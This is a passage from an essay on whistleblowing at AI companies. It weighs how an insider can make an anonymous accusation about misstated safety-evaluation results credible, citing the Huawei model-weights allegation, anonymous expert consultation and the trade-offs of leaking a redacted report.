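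But his claim was easier to believe. He gave an informed opinion about the whole industry, and he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. The hypothetical employee accuses two managers of misstating a result. The company would deny it, and the public would not hear a colleague confirm it unless one of the seven spoke.

A specific accusation becomes more credible when outsiders can test part of it. In 2025 a self-described employee of the Chinese technology company Huawei alleged anonymously that a team there had built its AI models from competitors' weights. A research group had already compared one of Huawei's published models with one from Alibaba and found a correlation of 0.927 between their parameters. Similar comparisons usually give 0.7 or less. Huawei acknowledged drawing on open-source code but described that as common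 practice. The comparison supports the claim that the models are related, but not the account of what managers intended. It required no leaked weights, because Huawei had already released the model.

Her statement should therefore contain details that an authority can check, such as the report's title, the day of the meeting and the exact score. But each detail also helps the company work out who wrote it, so she has to choose between being credible and staying anonymous. Before she decides, she can use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell her whether the managers' complaint about the graders was reasonable, which she may be too close to the work to judge.

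Investigators are used to starting without proof. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits 16.5%. A statement that includes a file location is useful to an agency because investigators then know where to look.

Journalists and the public cannot order the company to open the file. If every authority refuses to look, she is left with a precise accusation, a hash that proves nothing without the document, and a former employer that says it dismissed her for mishandling information. At that point, a leaked copy of the report would persuade many more people. A copy with the dangerous answers blacked out might do so at little risk to the public, though at great legal risk to her. The full report might persuade a few more, but anyone who wanted the method could then read it.
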